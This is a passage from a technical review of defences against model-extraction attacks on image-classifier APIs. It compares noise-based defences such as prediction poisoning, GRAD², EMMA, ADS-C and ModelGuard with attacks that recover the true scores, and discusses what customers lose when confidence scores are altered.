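Orekondy and colleagues tested the method with and without the label constraint. The label-preserving variant, MAD-argmax, mixes in only answers that keep the original class on top, such as (0.5, 0, 0.5). At the same distortion of 0.4, it would return (0.55, 0.15, 0.30) for the fox photograph, which turns the step by 45°. This angle is larger than the one the unconstrained variant achieves, so the shortcut does not always find the best answer.

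The experiments covered six image classifiers and four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. In the variant without the label constraint, the API lost 1 to 2% of its accuracy. The surrogates' accuracy fell by 30 to 53% on MNIST and by 13 to 28% on CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Against Knockoff Nets, the strongest attack in the tests, surrogate accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the API lost less than one percentage point. On CUB200, surrogate accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the API lost two points.

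Prediction poisoning also brought the MNIST surrogate below 80% accuracy with less distortion, 0.95 compared with about 1.5 for either the reverse sigmoid or random noise. Even 0.95 is more than many customers would accept. On CIFAR-10, a distortion just under 1 turned the surrogate's average training step by only 25°, even when the provider knew the surrogate's exact weights. At that angle, training still moves in roughly the right direction, so the noise slows learning but doesn't reverse it.

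In practice the provider does not know those weights, so it has to calculate the directions gₖ on its own stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from a stand-in with fixed random weights. The method still worked when the imitator chose a different architecture or optimiser, or sent each image several times.

The calculation needs a backward pass through the stand-in for each class, so the running time grows with the number of classes. A prediction on CIFAR-10 took 8.6 milliseconds instead of 1.9. On Caltech-256, which has 256 kinds of object, it took 816 milliseconds instead of 4.9, although a more efficient stand-in reduced this to about 300.

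### Gradient redirection

Mazeika and colleagues found a cheaper way to interfere with training. In gradient redirection, the provider picks a target direction z and chooses the scores that push the surrogate's step as far along z as possible:

maximise (Σₖ rₖgₖ) · z

subject to r being a valid list of probabilities with a distortion of at most ε. This problem has no label constraint. Because the objective is linear in r, a simple procedure finds the exact optimum. The provider calculates the value gₖ · z for each class, then moves ε/2 of probability to the class with the highest value, taking it from the lowest-valued class first and from the next lowest when that one runs out.

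For the fox photograph and the same simplified surrogate, suppose the target is the opposite of the true step: −0.27 for fox, +0.03 for dog and +0.23 for cat. With a distortion limit of 0.4, the procedure moves 0.2 from fox to cat and returns (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). The surrogate's step becomes (+0.07, −0.03, −0.03), which makes 21% as much progress in the true direction as the true step, compared with 37% under prediction poisoning. It points the same way as the step from a hard label but is a tenth as long. At a distortion of 0.5, fox and cat would tie at 0.35, and beyond that the predicted label would change to cat.

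When the noise opposes the true step on every input, the noise on one photograph can cancel the noise on another. The full defence, GRAD², therefore uses the same target for every input, a vector of ones, so that the effects add up. This target would not affect the simplified surrogate, because adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the scores unchanged, but it does disturb a deep network.

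Mazeika and colleagues also avoid the separate backward pass for each class. Their method adds computation equivalent to about three forward passes through the stand-in, however many classes there are. In their timings, a query took 0.04 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 seconds on CUB200, compared with 0.15 and 2.66 seconds for prediction poisoning. Orekondy and colleagues measured much shorter times for prediction poisoning, their own method, on different hardware, so the ratios between the two methods' times are more informative than the absolute figures.

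The table gives surrogate accuracy when every defence has an average distortion of 0.5 and the imitator sends photographs of the same kinds of object as those in the training data. "Random" means mixing in a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| Random | 90.7% | 61.5% | 49.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 90.7% | 62.0% | 54.1% |
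| Prediction poisoning | 90.5% | 57.4% | 48.3% |
| GRAD² | 84.5% | 55.9% | 44.4% |

At a distortion of 0.1, no defence in this comparison lowered the surrogate's accuracy by more than about two and a half points on any of the three datasets. At 0.5, GRAD² did best, but the surrogate was still 84.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. The reverse sigmoid did no better than random noise on CIFAR-10 and worse on CUB200, which suggests that its earlier success came mainly from how much it distorted the scores.

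GRAD² trains its stand-in on the imitator's own queries, and the experiments assume that the imitator sends all of them before training begins. A real provider might not have this advantage. If it could not tell imitators from customers, it would have to keep retraining the stand-in on all its traffic. Training the stand-in matters, because stand-ins with random weights, as in prediction poisoning, predicted the surrogate's behaviour very poorly in these tests. Architecture mattered much less, as GRAD² worked almost as well when the surrogate was a different type of network from the stand-in.

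### A fixed matrix of noise

Gradient-based methods have to run a stand-in for every query. Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, move this work to a training phase before the API goes live. Their method, EMMA, learns a table T with one row and one column per class. The API multiplies the scores by this table:

rₖ = Σⱼ pⱼ Tⱼₖ

Each row shows how the method redistributes the probability of one class, as shares that add up to 1. A small table with invented numbers illustrates the effect.

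| Original class | Share to fox | Share to dog | Share to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The fox photograph's scores become (0.43, 0.25, 0.32), so "fox" still ranks first but dog and cat swap places. Each class keeps the largest share of its own probability, which guarantees that the label stays the same when the model is certain. The method preserves most other labels too, but it can change one when the top two scores are close. Scores of (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) become (0.395, 0.325, 0.28), which changes the label from "dog" to "fox".

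Wu and colleagues learn the table by training a stand-in on the altered scores and adjusting the table as they go. The loss has two parts, balanced by a weighting factor. One favours a table that keeps a high score on the original label, and the other favours a table that makes the stand-in give that label a low score after one more training step. As in GRAD², the stand-in learns from the imitator's queries, though a table tuned for familiar images still gave considerable protection when the imitator sent unrelated ones. Once the API is running, the defence adds one matrix multiplication per query.

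The table below shows surrogate accuracy when the provider gives up one or five percentage points of its own accuracy.

| Original and images sent | No defence | 1 point lost | 5 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unrelated images | 85.2% | 61.8% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, similar images | 91.8% | 84.1% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated images | 52.0% | 28.0% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, similar images | 66.8% | 56.7% | 31.5% |
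| CUB200, unrelated images | 48.9% | 19.1% | 13.1% |
| CUB200, similar images | 62.1% | 36.4% | 26.3% |

These are larger effects than Wu and colleagues found for GRAD² for the same loss of accuracy. With similar images and a one-point loss, GRAD² left the CIFAR-10 surrogate at 87.3% and the CUB200 surrogate at 50.3%. But this comparison ignores distortion. One of the learned tables for CIFAR-10 has a noise rate of 77%, so a class keeps on average only 23% of its own probability, which is a distortion of about 1.5 for an input the model is certain about. Mazeika and colleagues would probably have excluded EMMA from their comparisons by accuracy, which leave out defences with a distortion above 1 because a provider can flatten the scores until they are almost useless without changing any labels.

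### The hard-label ceiling

Because an imitator can discard the scores, the protection of a label-only API is a ceiling for all label-preserving noise.

Under the reverse sigmoid, Lee and colleagues' surrogate agreed with the original on 40% of CIFAR-10 test images when it trained on the altered scores, and on 78% when it trained on the labels alone. Without any defence it agreed on 82%. The noise therefore lowered agreement by 42 points for an imitator unaware of it, but by only 4 for one that knew to ignore the scores. Training on labels took more queries, with 19,200 needed to reach 78% when 4,800 unaltered answers would have been enough. On MNIST, where scores helped most at the start, 19,200 labels did slightly less well than 300 scored answers. The paper bases its claim that the defence makes imitation up to 64 times slower on this comparison.

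Orekondy and colleagues saw the same thing with their label-preserving variant. It reduced surrogate accuracy by at least 20% on every dataset if the imitator trained on the scores, but an imitator who kept only the labels could recover all of the original performance. They also found that using labels alone reduced the accuracy of Knockoff Nets by only 0.2% on CIFAR-10 but by as much as 23.4% on CUB200. Label-preserving noise could therefore have almost no effect on an informed imitator of that CIFAR-10 classifier, but it might be worth using on the CUB200 bird classifier. The earlier finding that labels are a poorer substitute for scores when there are many classes or unsuitable images also applies here.

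Methods that sometimes change the label can exceed the ceiling. A CIFAR-10 surrogate trained only on labels from the unconstrained variant of prediction poisoning still lost nine points, because some of the labels were wrong. For GRAD², training on labels alone usually gave a worse copy than training on the altered scores, but it gave a better copy under the strongest noise. In both cases the extra protection comes from wrong answers, which customers also receive.

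### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers try to get around these limits. *D-ADD* (2025) argues that noise applied to every query has to stay small for customers' sake and so gives limited protection. It pairs the noise with a detector for malicious queries. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that imitators send unusual inputs. It optimises an ensemble of distilled models both to match the original on ordinary inputs and to be hard to copy.

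*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) again requires the predicted label to stay unchanged, and adapts antidistillation sampling, a defence designed for language models. The provider keeps two copies of a small stand-in network, one with its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse and the other with its weights shifted the opposite way. For each class, Δₖ measures how much more likely the class is under the worse copy than under the other, relative to the size of the shift. The API adds λΔₖ to the logarithm of each score and applies softmax again, which moves probability towards classes that become more likely as a surrogate gets worse. Each query requires two forward passes through a small network.

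With the same strength λ for every input, this worked badly. On CIFAR-100, a λ of 0.5 cost the surrogate 5.9 points and the API 12.2. Ullah and Khojasteh trace the problem to margins. The median margin on CIFAR-100 was 5.5, so moderate noise could not change the label of most images, but 13.4% of images had margins below 1 and were easily flipped. ADS-C therefore calculates a separate limit for each input. If t is the top class and z now stands for the logits, t stays on top as long as

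λ ≤ (zₜ − zⱼ) / (Δⱼ − Δₜ)

for every rival class j with a larger Δ than t. For the fox photograph, with logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 and invented Δ values of −1, 0 and 3, dog would catch up with fox at a λ of 0.69 and cat at 0.45, so the limit is 0.45.

With these limits, the API's accuracy did not change, while the surrogate's fell by 17.4 points on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Ullah and Khojasteh overlook the label-preserving variant of prediction poisoning when they say that no earlier noise-based defence guarantees the label for every query. Their improvement is a limit that a provider can calculate directly from the margins.

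The ceiling still applies, because an imitator can ignore the altered scores and train only on labels. A surrogate trained that way did 17.1 points better on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points better on CIFAR-10 than one trained on the altered scores. Given the losses above, an imitator who knew to do this lost about 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10. The paper correctly says that the defence removes the incentive to train on scores, but that incentive was already small in these tests, where the imitator had images like the training data.

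Label-preserving noise is also harder to justify to customers when the model is confident. On CIFAR-10, Ullah and Khojasteh's classifier gave its top class a median score above 0.99999. Treating a hard label as a score of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest would distort the scores for such an image by less than 0.0001, far below the 0.5 or more at which the older methods begin to hurt a naive imitator. For most images, a hard label would therefore be closer to the model's original scores than the noisy scores are, but it would not show which images the model was unsure about, a problem covered in a later section. Caliber, the 2026 defence by Wang and colleagues, does not guarantee that the label stays the same. It adds random noise to the logits, so some returned labels differ from the original model's, and the number that differ rises with the amount of noise.

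## Recovering the true scores from altered ones

An imitator who discards noisy scores and trains only on the labels loses any information left in the scores. If the noise follows a fixed rule that the imitator knows, they can instead try to work out the true scores and train on those.

### Reversing a known rule

EMMA, which multiplies each score list by a fixed table, is the easiest case. The small example table in the previous section changed the fox photograph's scores from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.43, 0.25, 0.32), a distortion of 0.44. An imitator who had that table could recover the exact true scores by solving three equations in three unknowns. If the table is reversible, as this one is, the defence works against an informed imitator only while the table stays secret.

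The reverse sigmoid has no exact inverse, because two different true scores can produce the same altered score. Lee and colleagues tested their defence against several imitators who knew about it. Some tried to reverse the noise, while others built the same reverse sigmoid into the surrogate or trained it with a different loss. None did better than an imitator who used only the labels, but later attacks did better than that imitator.

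### Learning to undo the noise

In *D-DAE* (2023), Chen, Guan and colleagues train a neural network to undo the noise. The network needs pairs of altered and true scores to learn from, but the API returns only altered scores. The imitator therefore creates the pairs by training a few small classifiers, collecting their scores on a set of images, and applying the provider's defence to those scores. The recovery network learns to turn the altered scores back into the originals. The imitator then runs the API's answers through it and trains the surrogate on the results. This should work best when the small classifiers' scores resemble the provider's.

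An imitator may not know which defence the provider uses, so D-DAE also includes a detector that tries to identify it from the answers. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two parts. In tests on five datasets and four defences, the attack raised surrogate accuracy by up to 82.42%. A gain that large suggests that the noise had badly damaged the surrogate, and the imitator could probably have avoided much of the damage by training on labels. The paper also reports promising results against unknown defences in commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

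### The Bayes estimator

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) worked out the best possible recovery. Many true score lists may lead to the same answer, and the imitator cannot tell which one is correct. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of these lists, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean, and a method that uses it as the guess a Bayes estimator.

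With the reverse sigmoid, for example, at the settings used earlier (β = 1, γ = 0.2), the API returns (0.513, 0.303, 0.184) for the fox photograph. At least four quite different lists of true scores would produce almost the same output.

| Possible true scores | Scores the API would return |
|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.513, 0.303, 0.184) |
| (0.66, 0.33, 0.01) | (0.515, 0.300, 0.185) |
| (0.81, 0.000001, 0.19) | (0.512, 0.306, 0.182) |
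| (0.997, 0.000002, 0.003) | (0.513, 0.302, 0.185) |

If all four lists of true scores are equally likely, the best guess is their average, about (0.77, 0.16, 0.08). For the fox photograph, this guess is worse than the returned scores, with an error of 0.33 instead of 0.17, measured in the same way as distortion. But the imitator has thousands of photographs, and some with the same returned scores will have had the other true scores. Averaged over the four possibilities, this guess reduces the error from 0.52 to 0.36. An imitator who knows that the model is usually confident can reduce it further by giving the last list more weight.

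Lee and colleagues' argument that an altered list could have up to 2^K possible originals is therefore weaker than it seems. Many of these can be ruled out because the true scores must add up to 1, and the imitator can get a useful estimate without identifying the right one.

A complete version of this attack would run the defence on every possible set of true scores and record the results in a lookup table. No computer could do that for thousands of queries with hundreds of classes each, so Tang and colleagues built a "partial Bayes" attack that handles each query separately and uses a sample of one million sets of scores. To keep the sample small, they drew 20 sets near each of the 50,000 true answers.

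A real imitator could not build this table because it does not have the true answers. Tang and colleagues point out that their simulated imitator is not told which true answer belongs to which query, and that they spread the samples widely. The table still gives the simulated attack an unrealistic advantage, which matters for some of the results below.

### How much error must remain

Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any imitator can recover the scores. Let P stand for the true scores of N inputs with K classes each, R for the scores the API returns, and P̂ for the imitator's estimate of P. Then

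E‖P̂ − P‖² ≥ (NK / 2πe) × exp(2h(P | R) / NK).

The left side is the expected squared error, summed over all NK scores. On the right, h(P | R) is the conditional entropy, which measures how spread out the possible true scores remain after the imitator sees the answers. The more uncertainty the answers leave, the larger the error must be, whatever recovery method the imitator uses.

Suppose an imitator is trying to recover a single score and knows only that it lies in an interval of width w, with every value equally likely. The entropy is then ln w, and the bound becomes w² / (2πe), or about w² / 17. The best guess is the middle of the interval, which has an expected squared error of w² / 12. For an interval from 0.5 to 0.7, the bound is 0.0023 and the expected squared error is 0.0033. Doubling the width makes both four times as large.

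The proof starts from the Bayes estimator, because no other estimator has a lower expected squared error. Its error equals the variance of the true scores given the altered ones. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so a distribution with a given entropy must have at least the variance of a normal distribution with that entropy.

As stated, the bound is uninformative because its right side is always zero. Each score list adds up to 1, so the last score follows from the others, and the entropy of all K scores together is minus infinity. Leaving out one score per list and replacing K with K − 1 fixes this. The corrected bound is still zero, as it should be, for a rule that the imitator can reverse exactly, such as the EMMA table above.

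The bound applies to errors in the recovered scores, and a second version applies to the surrogate's training loss. Neither predicts the surrogate's accuracy or affects an imitator who uses only the labels. *QUEEN* repeats the bound to support its own defence and names D-DAE and the partial Bayes attack as the greatest threats to that defence.

### Grouping similar score lists

ModelGuard has two variants, based on different assumptions about the imitator. Both keep the predicted label and limit the distortion of each answer to ε.

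ModelGuard-W is designed for an imitator that trains on the returned scores more or less as they are. It moves as much probability as the two constraints allow towards the classes that the original model scores lowest. For the fox photograph with a distortion limit of 0.4, it would return (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Choosing the best scores to return is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve exactly.

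Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard-S on the assumption that the imitator will use the best possible recovery method. The returned scores should therefore carry as little information about the true ones as the distortion limit permits. This is nearly the same problem as compressing data with a limited loss of quality, so they borrow a standard compression method, which sorts similar lists of scores into groups and replaces every list in a group with a single representative. An imitator who receives the representative can tell which group the true scores belong to, but not which list in that group is the true one.

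A hard label is an extreme case of this, since it puts every list with the same top class into one group. Rounding also forms groups, but it treats each score separately and creates far too many groups.

Queries arrive one at a time and need an immediate answer, so ModelGuard-S has to build its groups as it goes. It keeps a separate list of representatives for each predicted class, which ensures that the label never changes. For each query it does the following:

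1. Compute the true scores and find the list of representatives for their top class.
2. If no representative is within a distance of ε, add the true scores to the end of the list as a new representative.
3. Return the earliest representative on the list that is within ε.

The table covers four photographs, all with the predicted label "fox", at ε = 0.5. Distance uses the same measure as distortion.

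| True scores | Distance to existing representatives | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | none exist yet | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), a new representative |
| (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.20 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.60 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), a new representative |
| (0.78, 0.15, 0.07) | 0.36 and 0.24 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |

A photograph that starts a new group gets its true scores. The second photograph gets the scores of the first, so an imitator can't tell that the model scored it slightly higher for "cat". The third is too far from the first, which represents the existing group, so it starts its own group.

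The last photograph is within 0.5 of both representatives and closer to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), but the API returns (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) because it comes earlier on the list. The closer representative would distort the answer less, but the imitator may have sent the same photograph before that representative existed and received (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). A different answer now would reveal that the true scores lie between the two representatives. The imitator could then average the two answers to get (0.75, 0.175, 0.075), which is only 0.06 away from the true scores. ModelGuard-S always gives the same answer for the same photograph because it adds new representatives only at the end of the list and never changes their order.

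Tang and colleagues measured this leak by testing a version that always returned the closest representative. They sent 50,000 images twice, and between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the dataset. For the changed answers, averaging reduced the mean recovery error from 0.300 to 0.193 on Caltech256 and from 0.463 to 0.252 on CIFAR-10. These errors are straight-line distances, not the distortion measure used elsewhere. Fewer than 5% of answers changed, too few to have much effect on the surrogate, but the fixed order removes the leak without extra computation.

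### Testing seven defences

Tang and colleagues compared the two variants with five other defences on four image datasets. The original models were ResNet-50 for Caltech256 and CUB200, and VGG-16 for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Each surrogate had the same architecture as the original and started from weights trained on ImageNet.

The imitator sent 50,000 photographs from other collections, using ImageNet for the first two datasets and Tiny-ImageNet for the other two. In separate tests, the imitator started with 1,000 photographs and repeatedly altered them to generate about 50,000 queries. These queries produced much weaker surrogates, with at most 63.4% accuracy on Caltech256, so the results below all come from the tests with 50,000 photographs.

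With the photographs, the researchers tried seven ways of training the surrogate:

- on the returned scores as they were
- on the labels alone
- on the returned scores, with an extra task of recognising how far an image had been rotated
- on the average answer for three randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image, which they call smoothing
- on scores recovered by D-DAE
- on scores recovered by D-DAE+, a version that learns from the partial Bayes attack's lookup table
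- on scores recovered by the partial Bayes attack itself

The next table gives the surrogate's accuracy against each defence, using whichever of these worked best. Rounding keeps one decimal place, and adaptive misinformation alters answers only for unfamiliar inputs. Where a cell has two figures, they are for Caltech256 and CUB200.

| Defence | Surrogate, Caltech256 | Surrogate, CUB200 | Largest distortion | API accuracy |
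|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 71.3% | 0 | 85.7%, 82.2% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 82.8% | 71.4% | 1.01, 1.04 | 85.7%, 82.2% |
| Prediction poisoning | 82.8% | 71.2% | 1.00 | 85.7%, 82.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 82.8% | 71.6% | 2.00, 1.88 | 84.2%, 81.2% |
| Rounding | 81.8% | 66.3% | 1.00 | 85.7%, 82.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1.00 | 85.7%, 82.2% |
| Hard labels | 75.8% | 53.3% | 1.99 | 85.7%, 82.2% |
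| ModelGuard-S | 75.2% | 55.6% | 1.00 | 85.7%, 82.2% |

The reverse sigmoid and prediction poisoning gave almost no protection against the strongest attack. Two of the CUB200 surrogates did slightly better than the one trained on unaltered scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably not meaningful.

The reverse sigmoid's settings help explain its failure. Tang and colleagues set β to 0.008 to keep the distortion near 1.0 on Caltech256. At that strength, the noise adds at most 0.004 to each score before rescaling, though these small changes add up to a large total across 256 classes. Two true scores can produce the same altered score only if both are below about 0.002 or both are above about 0.998, so the imitator can recover any score in between almost exactly.

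Only hard labels and ModelGuard-S held up. ModelGuard-S appears to be slightly ahead on Caltech256, but the hard-label ceiling applies to it too, because an imitator could use smoothing on its labels alone, the attack that reached 75.8%. Tang and colleagues did not run that attack against ModelGuard-S. Even without it, hard labels were slightly ahead on Caltech256 by fidelity, limiting the imitator to 78.4% compared with 79.1% for ModelGuard-S. On CUB200, the scores from ModelGuard-S gave the imitator about two points more accuracy than labels did.

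The case for ModelGuard-S is therefore that it protects a model almost as well as hard labels while still returning scores. Users can use these scores to spot unfamiliar images, which usually get a lower top score. Tang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher top score than an unfamiliar one. ModelGuard-S kept the AUROC at 0.8 or above with distortion limits up to 0.75, and in most cases above 0.7 with limits up to 1.5. Hard labels always give an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

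The distortion column overstates how much hard labels would distort the answers most customers receive. Tang and colleagues explain in the instructions for their code that they measured distortion on the imitator's queries. These were unrelated photographs, and the researchers had trained the original models to give nearly equal scores to unfamiliar images. A hard label, read as a score of 1, distorts those nearly equal scores by almost 2. When the model is confident about a photograph, the distortion is close to 0.

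On CIFAR-10, the choice of defence made little difference because labels alone were enough to train a good copy. The best copy reached 87.9% accuracy without a defence, 86.2% with hard labels and 85.4% with ModelGuard-S. The defences had a larger effect on CIFAR-100, where the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 61.2% and 59.7%.

Tang and colleagues also varied the distortion limit from 0.25 to 2. ModelGuard-S gave the lowest surrogate accuracy against the partial Bayes attack at every limit, and the other defences did little until the limit was above about 1.5. ModelGuard-S adds very little to response time because it only compares each answer with the existing representatives. ModelGuard-W and prediction poisoning were noticeably slower.

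### What the imitator has to know

Only some of these results depend on the partial Bayes attack's initial advantage. The next table separates the attacks on CUB200, where imitating an unprotected model produced a surrogate with 71.3% accuracy.

| Defence | Returned scores | Labels only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 49.1% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
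| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 55.6% |

D-DAE does not use the true scores, but against prediction poisoning it still recovered about half of the accuracy gap between a surrogate trained on labels and one trained on unaltered scores. On Caltech256 it did better, reaching 80.2%, compared with 72.5% for labels and 83.0% without a defence. An informed imitator can therefore undo much of the older noise without the lookup table, but the finding that they can undo nearly all of it depends on the table.

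The evidence against ModelGuard-W is weaker. D-DAE made the surrogate worse than leaving the scores alone would have, and only the two attacks that used the table recovered useful scores. Without those two, an imitator facing ModelGuard-W would have done best to use labels. A provider still shouldn't rely on this, because nothing in ModelGuard-W's design prevents someone from building a better recovery method that doesn't need the true scores.

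All the recovery attacks assume that the imitator can run an exact copy of the defence. This is realistic for a published formula with one or two settings to guess, but less so for prediction poisoning, where the imitator would also need the provider's stand-in network, or for a secret table like EMMA's. Tang and colleagues also assume that the imitator knows the original model's architecture, can send unlimited queries and has as much computing power as they need. These assumptions are suitable for testing whether a defence is safe, but they probably overstate what most imitators could do.

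The test may overstate how well ModelGuard-S resists recovery. The bound guarantees that some error remains, but the researchers could not run the complete Bayes attack, and they acknowledge that their partial version may be biased. An imitator could also send many slightly altered copies of an image to find where the answer switches to another representative. Smoothing does something similar with three copies per image, and against ModelGuard-S it raised surrogate accuracy by about two points on Caltech256 and CIFAR-100 but not at all on CUB200. Nobody seems to have tested a more systematic search.

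The analysis leaves out random noise because an imitator can average it away by repeating each query. That reasoning fails if the provider adds the same noise every time an input is repeated, as Wang and colleagues suggest for Caliber.

There seem to be no independent replications of the ModelGuard results and no published attacks aimed at ModelGuard-S. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* includes both variants in a comparison that follows ModelGuard's protocol, but only for CIFAR-10, where the defences differ least. The code is public, and Tang and colleagues estimate that repeating the main experiments would take about 800 hours of computing. A smaller test of the two variants, using only the returned scores and the partial Bayes attack, would take less than 20 hours per dataset. Tang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but they expect the method to work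 for other tasks if the provider changes the constraints and the loss.

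## What users lose when scores are missing or distorted

Label accuracy and distortion don't measure how customers use the scores. Many customers use them to make decisions, and a small change to a score can reverse a decision even when the label stays correct.

### A fraud check

Suppose an online shop sends its payments to an API that labels them "legitimate" or "fraudulent". Checking a payment by hand costs $5 and, if the payment is fraudulent, prevents a loss of $100. If p is the probability of fraud, skipping the check costs 100p dollars on average, so a check is worthwhile when

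100p > 5, or p > 0.05.

A check is worthwhile when the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss it would prevent. A hard label is a poor substitute for the probability score in this decision, because with two classes the label changes only at 0.5.

In this example, three payments have fraud probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.40, and the API labels all of them "legitimate". The table compares the shop's expected costs when it receives the true scores, when it receives only labels and checks none of the payments, and when it receives scores altered by noise that leaves the labels unchanged.

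| Payment | True score | Cost with true scores | Cost with labels alone | Altered score | Cost with altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | $2, not checked | $2 | 0.12 | $5, checked |
| B | 0.08 | $5, checked | $8 | 0.00 | $8, not checked |
| C | 0.40 | $5, checked | $40 | 0.40 | $5, checked |
| Total | | $12 | $50 | | $18 |

The altered scores make the shop check A instead of B, which costs it $6. Label accuracy is the same in all three cases.

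The example assumes that the true scores are correct probabilities, that a check always catches fraud, that every fraud costs the same, and that the shop can check as many payments as it likes. It also assumes that a shop with only labels doesn't check payments labelled "legitimate". That shop could instead check all three payments for $15, which is less than it would pay if it trusted the altered scores.

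Checking every payment is cheap in this example only because two of the three are risky. If 97 more payments are added, each with a fraud probability of 0.001, the expected cost is $21.70 with true scores, $59.70 with no checks and $500 if every payment is checked.

The reverse sigmoid would lead the shop to check every payment. At β = 0.21 and γ = 0.2, the settings Tang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, it would return about 0.064 for each of the 97 safe payments, 0.059 for A, 0.105 for B and 0.404 for C, all above the shop's threshold of 0.05. If the shop knew about the noise, it could raise its threshold to 0.07 and go back to checking only B and C.

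Lee and colleagues expect the heavier noise on confident predictions to leave the decision unchanged in many applications. That is reasonable if the decision depends only on the predicted label. But the shop's decision depends on the score of the lower-ranked class, which the noise raises most when the model is most confident.

### What other uses need

Other uses depend on different properties of the scores, so they suffer from different kinds of change.

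| Use | What the scores must provide | What labels alone allow |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a threshold by cost | Correct probabilities near the threshold | One decision for each label |
| Ranking cases | The right order | Ties between all cases with the same label |
| Passing doubtful cases to a person | Lower top scores where errors are likely | A random choice of cases |
| Spotting unfamiliar inputs | Lower top scores on such inputs | Nothing from a single answer |
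| Combining models | Scores on comparable scales | A majority vote |
| Correcting for a different base rate | A correct probability for each case | A corrected average for each label |
| Monitoring drift | Scores that stay comparable over time | A count of how often each label appears |

A shop with enough staff for 20 checks a day needs to find the 20 riskiest payments. Halving every fraud probability would leave the payments in the same order, so this shop would still check the same 20. But the shop with a fixed threshold of 0.05 would stop checking payment B, whose score would fall from 0.08 to 0.04.

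Scores let a customer send doubtful cases to a person. For example, a model might give 800 of 1,000 photographs a top score of 0.95 and the other 200 a top score of 0.60. If it is right exactly that often, it makes 40 errors in the first group and 80 in the second. Sending the 200 doubtful photographs to a person removes 80 of the 120 errors and leaves the model with 95% accuracy on the rest. A customer with only labels would have to choose 200 photographs at random, which would remove about 24 errors.

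Researchers call this selective prediction, and the share of cases the model still answers is its coverage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested it on models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect individual records. Stronger privacy made selective prediction worse, and under strict privacy requirements, a model could have to answer considerably fewer cases to restore its performance. These results are only indirect evidence about altered API scores, because the noise affected the model itself.

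The AUROC results for ModelGuard-S directly measure how well its scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Tang and colleagues treat an AUROC of 0.7 as acceptable, but at that level an unfamiliar image gets a higher top score than a familiar one in about three of every ten pairs. The test was also fairly easy, because the unfamiliar images were textures or traffic signs and the researchers had trained the models to be unsure about images from outside their classes. A customer who gets only labels could train a separate detector on its own images.

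When an API returns only labels, users who combine models can't take the strength of each prediction into account. Suppose one model gives the fox photograph scores of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and another gives it (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). The average is (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), so the combined answer is "dog". With labels alone, each model has one vote and the result is a tie. A third model could break the tie, but its vote would count the same whether its top score was high or low.

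Base rates matter because a classifier's scores reflect how common each class was in its training data. Suppose 1% of the training payments were fraudulent, but 5% of the shop's payments are. The shop can convert each score to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply by

(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 5.2,

and convert back. Payment A's score rises from 0.02 to 0.096, so it now needs a check. The altered score of 0.00 for payment B would stay at zero whatever the factor.

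The shop can estimate its fraud rate from labels alone. Suppose tests on payments with known outcomes show that the API flags 80% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones. If it flags 3% of this month's payments, the fraud rate π satisfies

0.80π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.03,

which gives a π of about 0.025. The method extends to more classes by solving several equations together, and label-preserving noise has no effect on it. Like the correction above, it assumes that fraud has become more or less common but still looks the same to the classifier. The shop can also work out that about 0.5% of the payments labelled "legitimate" are fraudulent. This is below 5%, so if it has only labels, its best policy is to leave those payments unchecked. It still cannot tell which of them are the risky ones.

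A fall in the average top score can be a sign that a customer's inputs have changed, and it sometimes appears before the mix of predicted labels shifts. If the provider changes the strength of its noise without notice, the average may fall even though the inputs have not changed.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its scores match the frequency of the outcomes. For every class k and every score q,

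P(true class is k | score for k is q) = q.

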